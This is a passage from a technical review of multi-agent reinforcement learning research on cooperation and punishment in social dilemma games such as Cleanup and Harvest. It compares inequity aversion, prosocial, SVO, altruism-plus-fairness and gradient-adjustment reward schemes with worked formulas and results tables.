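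Antisocial punishment did a great deal of harm. In Boston, where it was rare, students contributed 9.3 tokens on average without punishment and 18 with it. In Athens, where antisocial punishment was common, they contributed 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly change cooperation. Across groups, an extra point of punishment aimed at free-riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. An extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 lower after allowing for differences between cities.

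These results are a serious problem for the supplement's assumption if the agents are modeled on people. They also conflict with the 1999 utility function. Everyone gets the same return from the pot, so a player who contributed more than you has less money than you, and aversion to being behind gives you no reason to punish that player. The learning agents' smoothed rewards fit human behavior better. Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished cooperators more after being punished themselves in the previous round, and revenge is their leading explanation. The students did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was one of the high contributors. An envious agent that was recently fined has a similar incentive to punish cooperators, because they are now ahead of it.

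### Punishing what the group punishes

A rival account bases punishment on social norms instead of earnings. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a second neural network, a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a scene enough to zap someone. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent was in range to zap another, and whether it did. An agent receives an intrinsic reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not. The agents do not need to see one another's rewards.

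The researchers used two games in which agents had to both agree on what to do and do their share. One is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where no apples grow if agents clean both kinds equally. In the other, berries come in three colours and grow faster if one colour dominates. An agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey after eating, so others can recognise free-riders. In both games, groups with the classifier earned more reward than groups without it, even after accounting for the reward lost to punishment.

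The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from better targeting. Vinitsky and colleagues measured how likely agents of each colour were to be zapped in the berry game, and found that agents were punished more when they departed from the group's established colour. The 2018 Harvest experiment lacks this kind of evidence.

Groups can also learn bad norms. Some settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred red or green. The researchers also had to freeze the classifier partway through training, because otherwise the collective return rose early and then fell. They suspect that the classifier either began to recommend punishing cooperators, because random exploration kept exposing them to zaps, or forgot how to judge behaviour that had disappeared. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* argues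 that people can get stuck with wasteful rules as well, based on a game in which the group's norm was inefficient.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn to enforce a rule that the experimenter fixed in advance. Eight agents forage for plentiful berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, further berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. When the poisonous berry is taboo, eating it puts a mark on the agent that the others can see. An agent gains 15 points for hitting a marked agent and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one, and the target loses 35 either way.

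The agents did better with the taboo than without it, even counting the reward they gave up to enforce it. They did better still when the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, which gave them more practice at punishing. As in Harvest, prompt punishment taught agents to avoid an act whose harm came too late for them to learn from. But Köster and colleagues do not explain where the taboo came from. For people, *Norms emerge through iterated learning* suggests one origin. Participants passed advice about an unwise act, such as eating poisonous berries, down a chain, and by the fourth generation they took the act to be forbidden and punishable.

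Envy explains how punishment starts better than learned norms do. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to zap others even before the group has norms, while Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can only amplify whatever pattern appears in their early, mostly random zapping. But envy cannot explain why anyone would punish an agent for eating poison, since that agent harms only itself and falls behind. Envy also did not help in Cleanup, whereas learned norms helped in the version with two kinds of pollution.

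Norms also better explain the differences between societies. In Herrmann and colleagues' data, antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A preference about payoffs would have to differ between countries to produce this pattern, and the formula doesn't explain why it would. There is some direct evidence that people copy how others punish. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026), 314 Canadians chose how they would react to various breaches of social norms. After seeing other people mostly choose one reaction (gossip, exclusion or confrontation), participants chose it more often themselves, even for breaches they had not seen the others judge. However, the situations were hypothetical, and participants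 were learning more about how to punish than about what to punish.

Agents can learn a norm's content without punishment. Those in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) inferred shared rules by watching experienced agents, but the paper leaves open what would motivate a selfish agent to comply. In the other models, the designer supplies the motive to punish, either as a weight on being behind or as a bonus for the right kind of zap. A bonus carries a risk, since *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that paying people to punish undermines cooperation, in a game where the punisher could take money from a player whether or not that player had shared fairly. Köster and colleagues' agents can profit from a zap only if it hits a marked agent, but this safeguard works because the game identifies every offender correctly.

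## Other social preferences and mixed populations

Under inequity aversion, others' rewards affect an agent only by how much they differ from its own. Other researchers have built agents that are rewarded directly for the apples their neighbours collect, aim for a set split of rewards between themselves and the group, or combine altruism with fairness. Some of these agents have outperformed inequity-averse ones in Cleanup, but their designers ran the tests.

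### Three formulas and one example

Suppose an agent has earned 4 apples and each of the others has earned 1. A selfish agent values this outcome at 4. The Fehr–Schmidt formula with $\beta = 0.6$ subtracts 0.6 for each of the 3 apples by which the agent is ahead, which leaves 2.2. Let $r_i$ be the agent's own reward, here 4, and $\bar r_{-i}$ the mean reward of the others, here 1.

The simplest alternative is to add the others' rewards to the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent's utility as

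$$U_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r_{-i}$$

They wrote it for two players, so the mean is the partner's reward. An agent with $w = 0$ is selfish, one with $w = 0.5$ weighs both rewards equally, and one with $w = 1$ is selfless. At $w = 0.5$, the example is worth 2.5.

Social value orientation (SVO) is a concept from psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward. They express the actual split as an angle, and penalise the agent for any difference between this angle and its target $\theta^*$:

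$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad U_i = r_i - \kappa\,|\theta^* - \theta|$$

The angle is 0 degrees when the agent has everything, 45 degrees when it has as much as the others' average, and 90 degrees when it has nothing and they have something. In the example it is 14 degrees, so an agent with a target of 45 degrees misses by 31 degrees, or 0.54 radians. With $\kappa = 0.2$, its utility is 3.89. (The formula leaves the unit open. In degrees, the penalty would be 57 times as large.)

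Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, join altruism with fairness. The paper's date is uncertain, because it uses the template of a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026. Its utility comes from a formula that economists use to describe how well one good can replace another:

$$U_i = \left((1-w)\,r_i^{\,\rho} + w\,\bar r_{-i}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

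With $\rho = 1$, the utility reduces to the prosocial formula. (The paper's text gives $\rho = 0$ as the value that ignores inequality, but its equation gives $\rho = 1$.) As $\rho$ falls, a high reward for one side compensates less for a low reward on the other. Near $\rho = 0$, the utility is close to a weighted geometric mean, like Nash welfare. With $w = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the settings Wei and colleagues chose for Cleanup, the utility in the example is 1.58.

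The table compares the formulas on this outcome and three others.

| Preference | Own 4, others 1 | Own 1, others 4 | Everyone 1 | Everyone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Inequity aversion, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$ | 2.2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Prosocial, $w = 0.5$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| SVO, 45° | 3.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 4 |
| SVO, 90° | 3.73 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.84 |
| Altruism plus fairness | 1.58 | 2.74 | 1 | 4 |

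An inequity-averse agent would much rather have 1 apple like everyone else than have 1 while the others have 4. The prosocial agent and the agent with altruism plus fairness both prefer the unequal outcome, because more apples get eaten. The SVO penalties are individually small but accumulate, because a learning agent receives them at every step. They also depend only on the ratio of the rewards, so the penalty is the same for a lead of 4 apples to 1 as for a lead of 400 to 100.

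### When one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether a designer who controls only one agent would gain by making it care about its partner. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives less than foraging.

Suppose hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability $q$ earns $2q - 2(1-q)$ on average by hunting and 1 by foraging, so it hunts only if $q$ is at least 75%. For an agent with $w = 0.5$, the threshold drops to 37.5%. This agent also values its partner's reward, so hunting alone is less bad when the partner gets the safe reward, and foraging is riskier because it may leave the partner to hunt alone.

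A prosocial agent therefore starts hunting sooner, and its partner learns that hunting is worthwhile. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's $w$ enlarges the set of starting points from which the pair ends up hunting. In their simulations with learning agents, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also benefits because it ends up in the equilibrium that gives it more reward.

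This works because both players prefer the same equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with $w = 0.5$ does best by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner does best by defecting, which earns it 4 and leaves the prosocial agent with 0. The theorem doesn't cover games with a greed motive, such as Cleanup.

Larger groups were harder even in the Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network where each agent made a single choice that applied to its games with all its neighbours. One prosocial agent could help a great deal at the centre of a star, where it played everyone. When all the agents played each other, even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. The same happened in a game where the lowest effort by any member determined how much everyone earned.

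With more than two players, the designer also has to choose between the mean and the total of the others' rewards. In Fehr and Schmidt's four-player public-goods game with a return of 0.4, each token contributed costs the contributor 0.6 and gives 0.4 to each of the other three. Contributing is worthwhile if $w$ is at least 0.6 with the mean, or at least one third with the total. Either threshold stays the same however many others contribute, so one selfish member can free-ride on a prosocial group but cannot make the others stop contributing, whereas under inequity aversion one selfish member sometimes can.

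Guo and colleagues used the same kind of sharing in the experiments where agents in Clean Up did best when they valued another agent's apple half as much as their own. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With seven agents, a ratio of one half means each agent keeps a quarter of its reward, which corresponds to $w = 0.75$ in the prosocial formula. An agent can therefore put three quarters of the weight on the other agents and still value its own apple twice as much as any one of theirs.

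### Populations of thirty

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so an agent regularly met new combinations of partners, whereas Hughes and colleagues had trained fixed groups of five. The agents learned with an actor-critic method, and McKee and colleagues smoothed the rewards as in the 2018 work before calculating the angles. The two games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies permanently when an agent eats its last apple.

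In uniform populations, all 30 agents shared a target of 0 degrees (selfish), 45 degrees (equal shares) or 90 degrees (altruistic). In mixed populations, McKee and colleagues drew each agent's target from a bell curve with a mean between 15 and 75 degrees. They trained four uniform populations for each target and 16 mixed populations for each mean. The table gives the average collective return and equality at the end of training.

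| Population | Angle | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
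| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The totals seem to cover all 30 agents, because otherwise they would not fit the median returns in the paper. If so, the best result in Cleanup is about 65 apples per agent, or 320 for a group of five. This is in the same range as the 275 that Jaques and colleagues reported for the inequity-averse groups of 2018, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

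Uniform altruists collected the most apples in HarvestPatch, followed by mixed populations around 75 degrees. In Cleanup, these mixed populations earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. Mixed populations around 60 degrees varied widely in Cleanup (a standard deviation of 335 around a mean of 318.5), probably because some had learned to keep the river clean and others had not.

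McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but the table supports this less well than it seems to. They trained no uniform population at 75 degrees, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in average generosity as well as in diversity. The table includes both uniform and mixed populations only at an average of 45 degrees. At that average, mixing raised the Cleanup return from 1.1 to 6.3, which is still almost nothing, and the HarvestPatch return by about 15%, well within the spread between runs. Among the mixed populations, wider variation went with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

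The agents in each population also had fairly similar preferences. The widest bell curve had a standard deviation of 11 degrees, so a population centered on 75 degrees had hardly any agents below 50. The results therefore don't show whether generous agents can make up for selfish ones, which agents averse to being ahead struggled to do.

### Equal shares of nothing

Selfish agents were bound to do badly in Cleanup, but it is more surprising that agents trained to prefer equal shares also failed. McKee and colleagues do not explain why, but the formula suggests two reasons.

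The intrinsic reward depends only on the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' mean, so five agents with one apple each get the same intrinsic reward as five agents with a hundred each. When nobody has earned anything, the ratio is undefined and the programmer has to choose an angle. Agents with a 45-degree target are still rewarded for collecting apples themselves, as selfish agents are, but their preference for equality adds no incentive to raise everyone's rewards together.

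The other reason is that the penalty applies on both sides of the target. An agent that cleans while its neighbours eat has an angle of 90 degrees, and one that eats while its neighbours get nothing has an angle of 0. The target is 45 degrees, so both receive the same penalty, although only the second agent has any apples. The equal-shares agent thus combines guilt with envy, and in the 2018 experiments aversion to being behind had already failed to get the river cleaned.

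Smoothing makes this worse than under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. As old rewards fade, the agent's own smoothed reward and the others' mean shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If a neighbour eats the only apple, an agent with a 45-degree target receives the full penalty at every step until someone eats again. With McKee and colleagues' $\kappa$ of 0.1 for Cleanup and angles in radians, the penalty is about 0.08 per step, so over 13 steps at the river it adds up to about the reward for one apple.

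For an altruist, the same event removes the penalty altogether, because its angle now matches its target of 90 degrees. Altruists therefore have a strong incentive to clean once they learn that cleaning increases the others' rewards.

The equality score of 0.54 for these populations neither supports nor refutes this explanation, because with a collective return of about one apple, the score depends mostly on which agent happened to find it. The choice of $\kappa$ may also have contributed. McKee and colleagues picked the values that worked best for uniform populations of 20 altruists and used them for all agents, so a different weight might have suited the equal-shares agents better.

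### Equality and unfamiliar partners

The uniform altruists earned high returns but split them very unequally. Their equality was 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, because most of them worked or held back while a few ate nearly all the apples. Some agents had to eat even though every agent preferred that the others have the apples, and McKee and colleagues describe these few as taking on the burden of being selfish. An agent with a target of 75 degrees still wants the others to have nearly four times as much as it does. No group can arrange this for all its members, but the target leaves each agent some reason to eat. The mixed populations around 75 degrees had an equality of 0.76 in HarvestPatch and 0.87 in Cleanup.

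McKee and colleagues used the median return to measure how well a typical member had learned the game. It was higher in mixed than in uniform populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. However, these figures average over all the angles in each group, and a third of the uniform populations were purely selfish. They also come from agents playing with members of their own population, so they don't measure whether agents could cooperate with those from other populations.

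To study the agents' behavior, McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population per game and recorded 100 episodes. Agents with higher angles left the last apple in a patch alone more often, kept further away from others while harvesting, and cleaned more waste. They also went to the river while apples were still in view instead of waiting for the orchard to run out. Most agents ended up with a somewhat more selfish split than their target.

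Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested the link between diversity and unfamiliar partners directly. They dropped the target ratio and the smoothing, and used the angle only to set two weights:

$$U_i = r_i \cos\theta^* + \bar r_{-i} \sin\theta^*$$

At 45 degrees, this is the prosocial formula with $w = 0.5$, multiplied by 1.41. Everyone earning 4 is therefore worth four times as much as everyone earning 1, and the others' apples always add to an agent's reward. The two versions of SVO differ on the point that seems to have mattered in Cleanup. Madhushani and colleagues did not include Cleanup.

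The researchers used a five-player game about mushrooms and spatial versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting and then meet. In the two-player games, they trained four agents with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, where a negative angle means wanting the other player to do badly. These agents behaved very differently from one another, while four selfish agents behaved much alike. The researchers then froze the agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as it could against them. They tested the new agent with partners it had never met, such as agents that copy their opponent's last move. The scores below are averaged over the tests, where 1 is the best result in a test and 0 is the worst.

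| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, and the margin there was 0.02, from three training runs. In that game, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its training partners had fixed habits of cooperating or defecting. Defecting is the best reply to both, so the agent learned to defect every time, which works badly against a partner that retaliates. In Chicken, the agent learned to adapt to its partner, but most of the test partners leaned towards defecting, and agents trained with selfish partners handled those at least as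 well. Differences in SVO reliably produced differences in behaviour, but training with these varied partners seldom made an agent better at dealing with unfamiliar ones.

### Altruism and fairness together

Wei and colleagues' agents compare expected future rewards rather than recent ones. After each episode, the program calculates each agent's return from every time step onwards, combines the returns using the utility formula, and trains the agent on the result. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore gets credit for the apples that both agents later eat.

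With $w = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an agent that eats ten apples while its partner gets none has a utility of 0.02. If the partner eats all ten, the agent's utility is 1.7, and if they eat five each, it is 5. The agent's utility is highest when it eats about 2.6 of the ten apples and its partner eats about 7.4. Two such agents each want the other to have more, which gives both a reason to clean.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, ten times for each method. In the harder setting, the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode on average.

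| Method | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism plus fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |

The pair's reward of 0.31 per step amounts to 310 per episode. Inequity-averse pairs earned barely more than selfish ones and did not clean more often. Wei and colleagues attribute their lower inequality mainly to the free-rider leaving some apples to the cleaner. Altruism plus fairness had a smaller advantage in the normal setting, where the beam always worked. Both agents cleaned in six of its ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

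Selfish pairs ended with one cleaner in every run. With only two players, an agent will apparently clean even for a free-rider if the alternative is no apples. This pattern resembles the game of Chicken and may also explain the two regular cleaners in the 2018 groups. It also makes two-player Cleanup an easier dilemma than the five-player game.

Agents that received the pair's average reward (prosocial agents with $w = 0.5$) cleaned almost as much as those with altruism plus fairness, but one agent did all the work, and they got fewer apples for the cleaning they did. Wei and colleagues also varied the altruism and fairness parts of their utility separately. In these pairs, more altruism led to more cleaning, but at the extreme the rewards and the work became very unequal. More fairness hardly changed the amount of cleaning but spread both the work and the apples more evenly.

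In Harvest, agents with altruism plus fairness earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for average-reward agents, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues used a single random seed here, so the order could partly be luck. Altruism again accounted for most of the gain. In groups of five, changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even a value of −10 only partly prevented the decline in apples. The authors add that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which could be a serious weakness in a group with selfish members.

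The comparison with inequity aversion is weak evidence against the 2018 agents. Wei and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves and do not report its weights, although they searched for good settings for their own method. They describe the baseline as penalising reward differences in both directions at the previous time step. If they meant this literally, the baseline agents lacked the smoothed rewards of the 2018 method. The 2018 groups that succeeded in Cleanup had five members and were averse only to being ahead.

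Intrinsic rewards can also depend on work instead of income. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents in Clean Up mainly dislike having a lower reputation than their peers and, to a lesser extent, dislike it when peers contribute much less than they do. Such an agent could tell whether a neighbour with few apples is idle or hard-working, which a guilty agent cannot do.

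### Adjusting the gradients

All these methods combine self-interest and concern for others into one number before the agent learns. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) keeps them separate. Each agent has one critic that predicts its own return and another that predicts the group's average return. Each prediction yields a gradient, the direction in which to shift the network's parameters to raise that return. We write $g_{\text{own}}$ for the gradient of the agent's own return and $g_{\text{group}}$ for that of the group's average return.

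If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it gives priority to whichever return is lower. An agent that expects less than the group's average follows its own gradient, but first removes the part that would harm the group:

$$g = g_{\text{own}} - \frac{g_{\text{own}} \cdot g_{\text{group}}}{\lVert g_{\text{group}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{group}}$$

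An agent that expects more than the average does the reverse, following the group's gradient after removing the part that would reduce its own return. Suppose a network has only two parameters, with $g_{\text{own}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{group}} = (-1, 1)$. A disadvantaged agent would move in the direction $(0.5, 0.5)$, which raises its own return without changing the group's. An advantaged agent would move in the direction $(0, 1)$, which raises the group's return without changing its own. The agent with 4 apples among neighbours with 1 each would count as advantaged.

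Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither return. They also prove that the gap between the two returns shrinks to zero, provided conflicts keep occurring while a gap remains, but they concede that this may not hold in practice. The proof covers a change to one agent's parameters, whereas in training all the agents change at once, so another agent's step can still cause a loss. The theorem is also consistent with every agent settling at the same poor return.

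They tested the method in versions of the SocialJax games with four agents, two of which always started in a better position, and averaged the results of four training runs. In Cleanup, their agents earned about as much in total as agents trained on the group's reward, and the worst-off agent earned more than under any other method. Inequity-averse agents, like selfish ones, failed to learn the game. In Harvest, the new method again had the highest returns, and inequity-averse agents did poorly.

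The Gini coefficients, where 0 means perfect equality, give a more mixed picture:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient adjustment | 0.223 | 0.093 |
| Weighted sum, ignoring conflicts | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Selfish | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group reward | 0.558 | 0.182 |

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents had slightly more equal rewards than agents trained with the new method, but their rewards were all low. In Cleanup, a simple weighted sum of the two gradients achieved most of the improvement in equality, so handling conflicts between the gradients separately added only a little.

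This comparison has the same weakness as the one by Wei and colleagues. Kim and Sycara do not use smoothed rewards in their formula for inequity aversion, and they do not report its weights. The two papers show that a simple version of inequity aversion is easy to beat, but neither reproduced the agents that succeeded in 2018.

All the methods in the table below require some knowledge of others' rewards. Those that aim for equality also assume that equal rewards are a sensible goal, which is doubtful when some agents can earn more than others.

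| Method | What it favours | What each agent needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Small gaps between an agent's recent rewards and each other agent's | Every agent's reward at each step | Accepts equal poverty; guilt needs most of the group to share it, and envy does not clean the river |
| Prosocial reward | High rewards for the agent and the others, however they are split | The others' mean or total reward | Selfish partners can exploit it; one agent may do all the work |
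| SVO with a target angle | A set ratio between the others' mean reward and the agent's own | The others' mean reward at each step | A 45° target failed in Cleanup; uniform altruists shared very unequally |
| Altruism plus fairness | High returns for everyone, with less value if anyone gets little | Every agent's return, after the episode ends | Seldom punishes free-riders; the Cleanup tests used only pairs |
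| Gradient adjustment | Whichever is lower, the agent's own return or the group's average | Every agent's reward, to train a second critic | Equality depends on conflicts recurring; it could settle at equal but low returns |

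## Comparing rewards when agents differ or cannot see each other's

An agent averse to being behind fines whoever is ahead of it. This protects an orchard only if agents get ahead by eating too many apples. That was a reasonable assumption in the 2018 games, since all five agents had the same abilities and received the same reward for each apple. Each agent could also see the others' rewards. In two 2026 papers, Demir and colleagues gave agents unequal rewards or abilities, and Mohamed and colleagues hid each agent's reward from the others.

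### Equal conduct, unequal rewards

Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if any of the payoffs $R$, $T$, $S$ and $P$ differs between the agents but each agent's payoffs still meet the conditions for a dilemma. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second prisoner has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to every sentence that prisoner can receive.

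| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Payoffs | Payoffs scaled to each prisoner's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Each prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does. But the second prisoner serves longer than the first in every row, even when the second defects and the first cooperates. In that case, anyone who judged their conduct by comparing their sentences would wrongly conclude that the first had exploited the second.

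The Fehr–Schmidt formula leads to the same mistake. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the second prisoner's utility is −6 − 5 = −11 if both cooperate, and −5 − 2 = −7 if the second defects while the first cooperates. Envy raises the gain from defecting from one year to the equivalent of four. The first prisoner is ahead in every row, so only guilt applies, and it makes cooperating the better choice whatever the second prisoner does. The first prisoner therefore cooperates and the second defects. If neither had an earlier conviction, the same weights would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

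### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues built asymmetric versions of two learning games. In Coins, red and blue coins appear one at a time on a grid shared by a red agent and a blue agent. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. If both take every coin they can reach, each ends up with a total reward of about zero, because half the coins they take are the other agent's colour.

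Their Harvest has ten agents. The beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps, as in Perolat and colleagues' forerunner, and does not fine it. The researchers made two unequal versions of each game:

| Game | Unequal rewards | Unequal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | One agent earns 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. Losing a coin to the other costs the low earner 1 and the high earner 3. | After one of the agents takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps. |
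| Harvest | Five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5. | Five agents have a beam with a wider radius. |

The agents learned independently through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each action's return and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each result is an average over ten training runs. The two baselines were inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO) with a target of 45 degrees. The researchers tuned the weights of both and checked the tuned agents in the ordinary, symmetric games.

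Inequity aversion failed badly in Harvest with unequal rewards. The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty for falling behind. They used $\alpha = 3$, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.9$. In a group of ten, each point by which one rival leads therefore lowers an agent's reward by about three points in total before the gap fades. If all ten agents ate equally often, a low-reward agent's envy penalties would total at least 30 times its reward from apples.

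However, the formula gives these agents no reason to stop collecting apples. When a low-reward agent is behind all five high-reward agents, eating an apple narrows five gaps and is worth about 8 units, sixteen times the apple's own reward. The agents more likely stand still because they fail to learn this. The penalty depends mostly on what five other agents do, so the effect of an agent's own apples is hard to detect.

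SVO agents kept moving, but those with low rewards seem to have attacked those with high rewards. Both types fired equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a high-reward agent brings the rewards closer together. The SVO formula does give low-reward agents that motive, but firing rates and time out of the game don't show who fired each shot. High-reward agents may also have been easier to hit if they spent more time among the apples.

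With unequal beams, inequity-averse agents did better than selfish ones in returns, sustainability and peace (how much of the time agents stay in the game), but the differences between the two types grew. In Coins with unequal pay, inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and the high-reward agent caused most of the difficulty. SVO improved little on selfish learning there. It also did worse than inequity aversion in symmetric Coins, where smoothed rewards can be negative. An exploiter and its victim can then have the same reward angle, since the angle is −45 degrees whether an agent has 2 and its partner −2 or the reverse.

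### Scaling, weights and local reports

Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods. The first is to compare each agent with its own record before comparing it with anyone else. The program keeps the highest and lowest values that the agent's smoothed reward has reached so far, and works out how far up this range the current value lies:

$$\text{scaled reward} = \frac{\text{current value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

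The penalties then compare these scaled rewards, which run from 0 to 1. In the prison example, scaling by the range of possible payoffs gives both prisoners 0.67 when both cooperate, so neither counts as ahead. A prisoner who exploits the other counts as ahead, however long the sentences are.

Scaling also shrinks the penalties, since two scaled values can never differ by more than 1, while the agent's own reward stays in its original units. In the prison example, the guilt weight must now exceed 1 to stop a prisoner from exploiting a cooperator, whereas a weight of one third was enough in the unscaled game without the earlier conviction.

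The second change multiplies both inequity weights by a factor $\phi$ that depends on the type of agent. The table lists $\phi$ and the resulting weights for each type.

| Version | Agent | $\phi$ | Weight on being behind | Weight on being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Low-reward | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| | High-reward | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Coins, unequal powers | Standard | 13.5 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
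| | Changes which coins appear | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low-reward | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| | High-reward | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Harvest, unequal powers | Standard | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| | Wide beam | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |

The factor $\phi$ is meant to hold agents with more influence over the environment to a stricter standard of social responsibility, but the numbers fit this aim only partly. A stricter standard would mean more guilt, but $\phi$ raises envy in the same proportion. In Harvest, where the weight on envy was already 60 times the weight on guilt, the advantaged agents mainly became more envious. In the second version of Coins, the agent whose defection changes which coins appear has the smaller factor.

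The researchers set these factors by hand and suggest that future agents could learn them. Until then, a designer must know in advance which agents have an advantage and roughly how large it is. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, instead use a principal, a separate party that offers the agents contracts. The principal learns one linear contract for all the agents, which evens out their results in a sequential social dilemma without lowering overall performance. The designer no longer needs a factor for each type of agent but has to build a concern for fairness into the principal.

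The third change limits what agents know about each other. An agent learns the current scaled reward of any agent in its view. For an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent record held by one of the agents it can see. Information about a distant agent therefore passes from neighbour to neighbour and arrives late, although in Harvest the records soon became fairly recent as training went on. The method still needs every agent to report its own reward truthfully. The program handled the exchange in the experiments, but an agent free to understate its reward could avoid its neighbours' envy.

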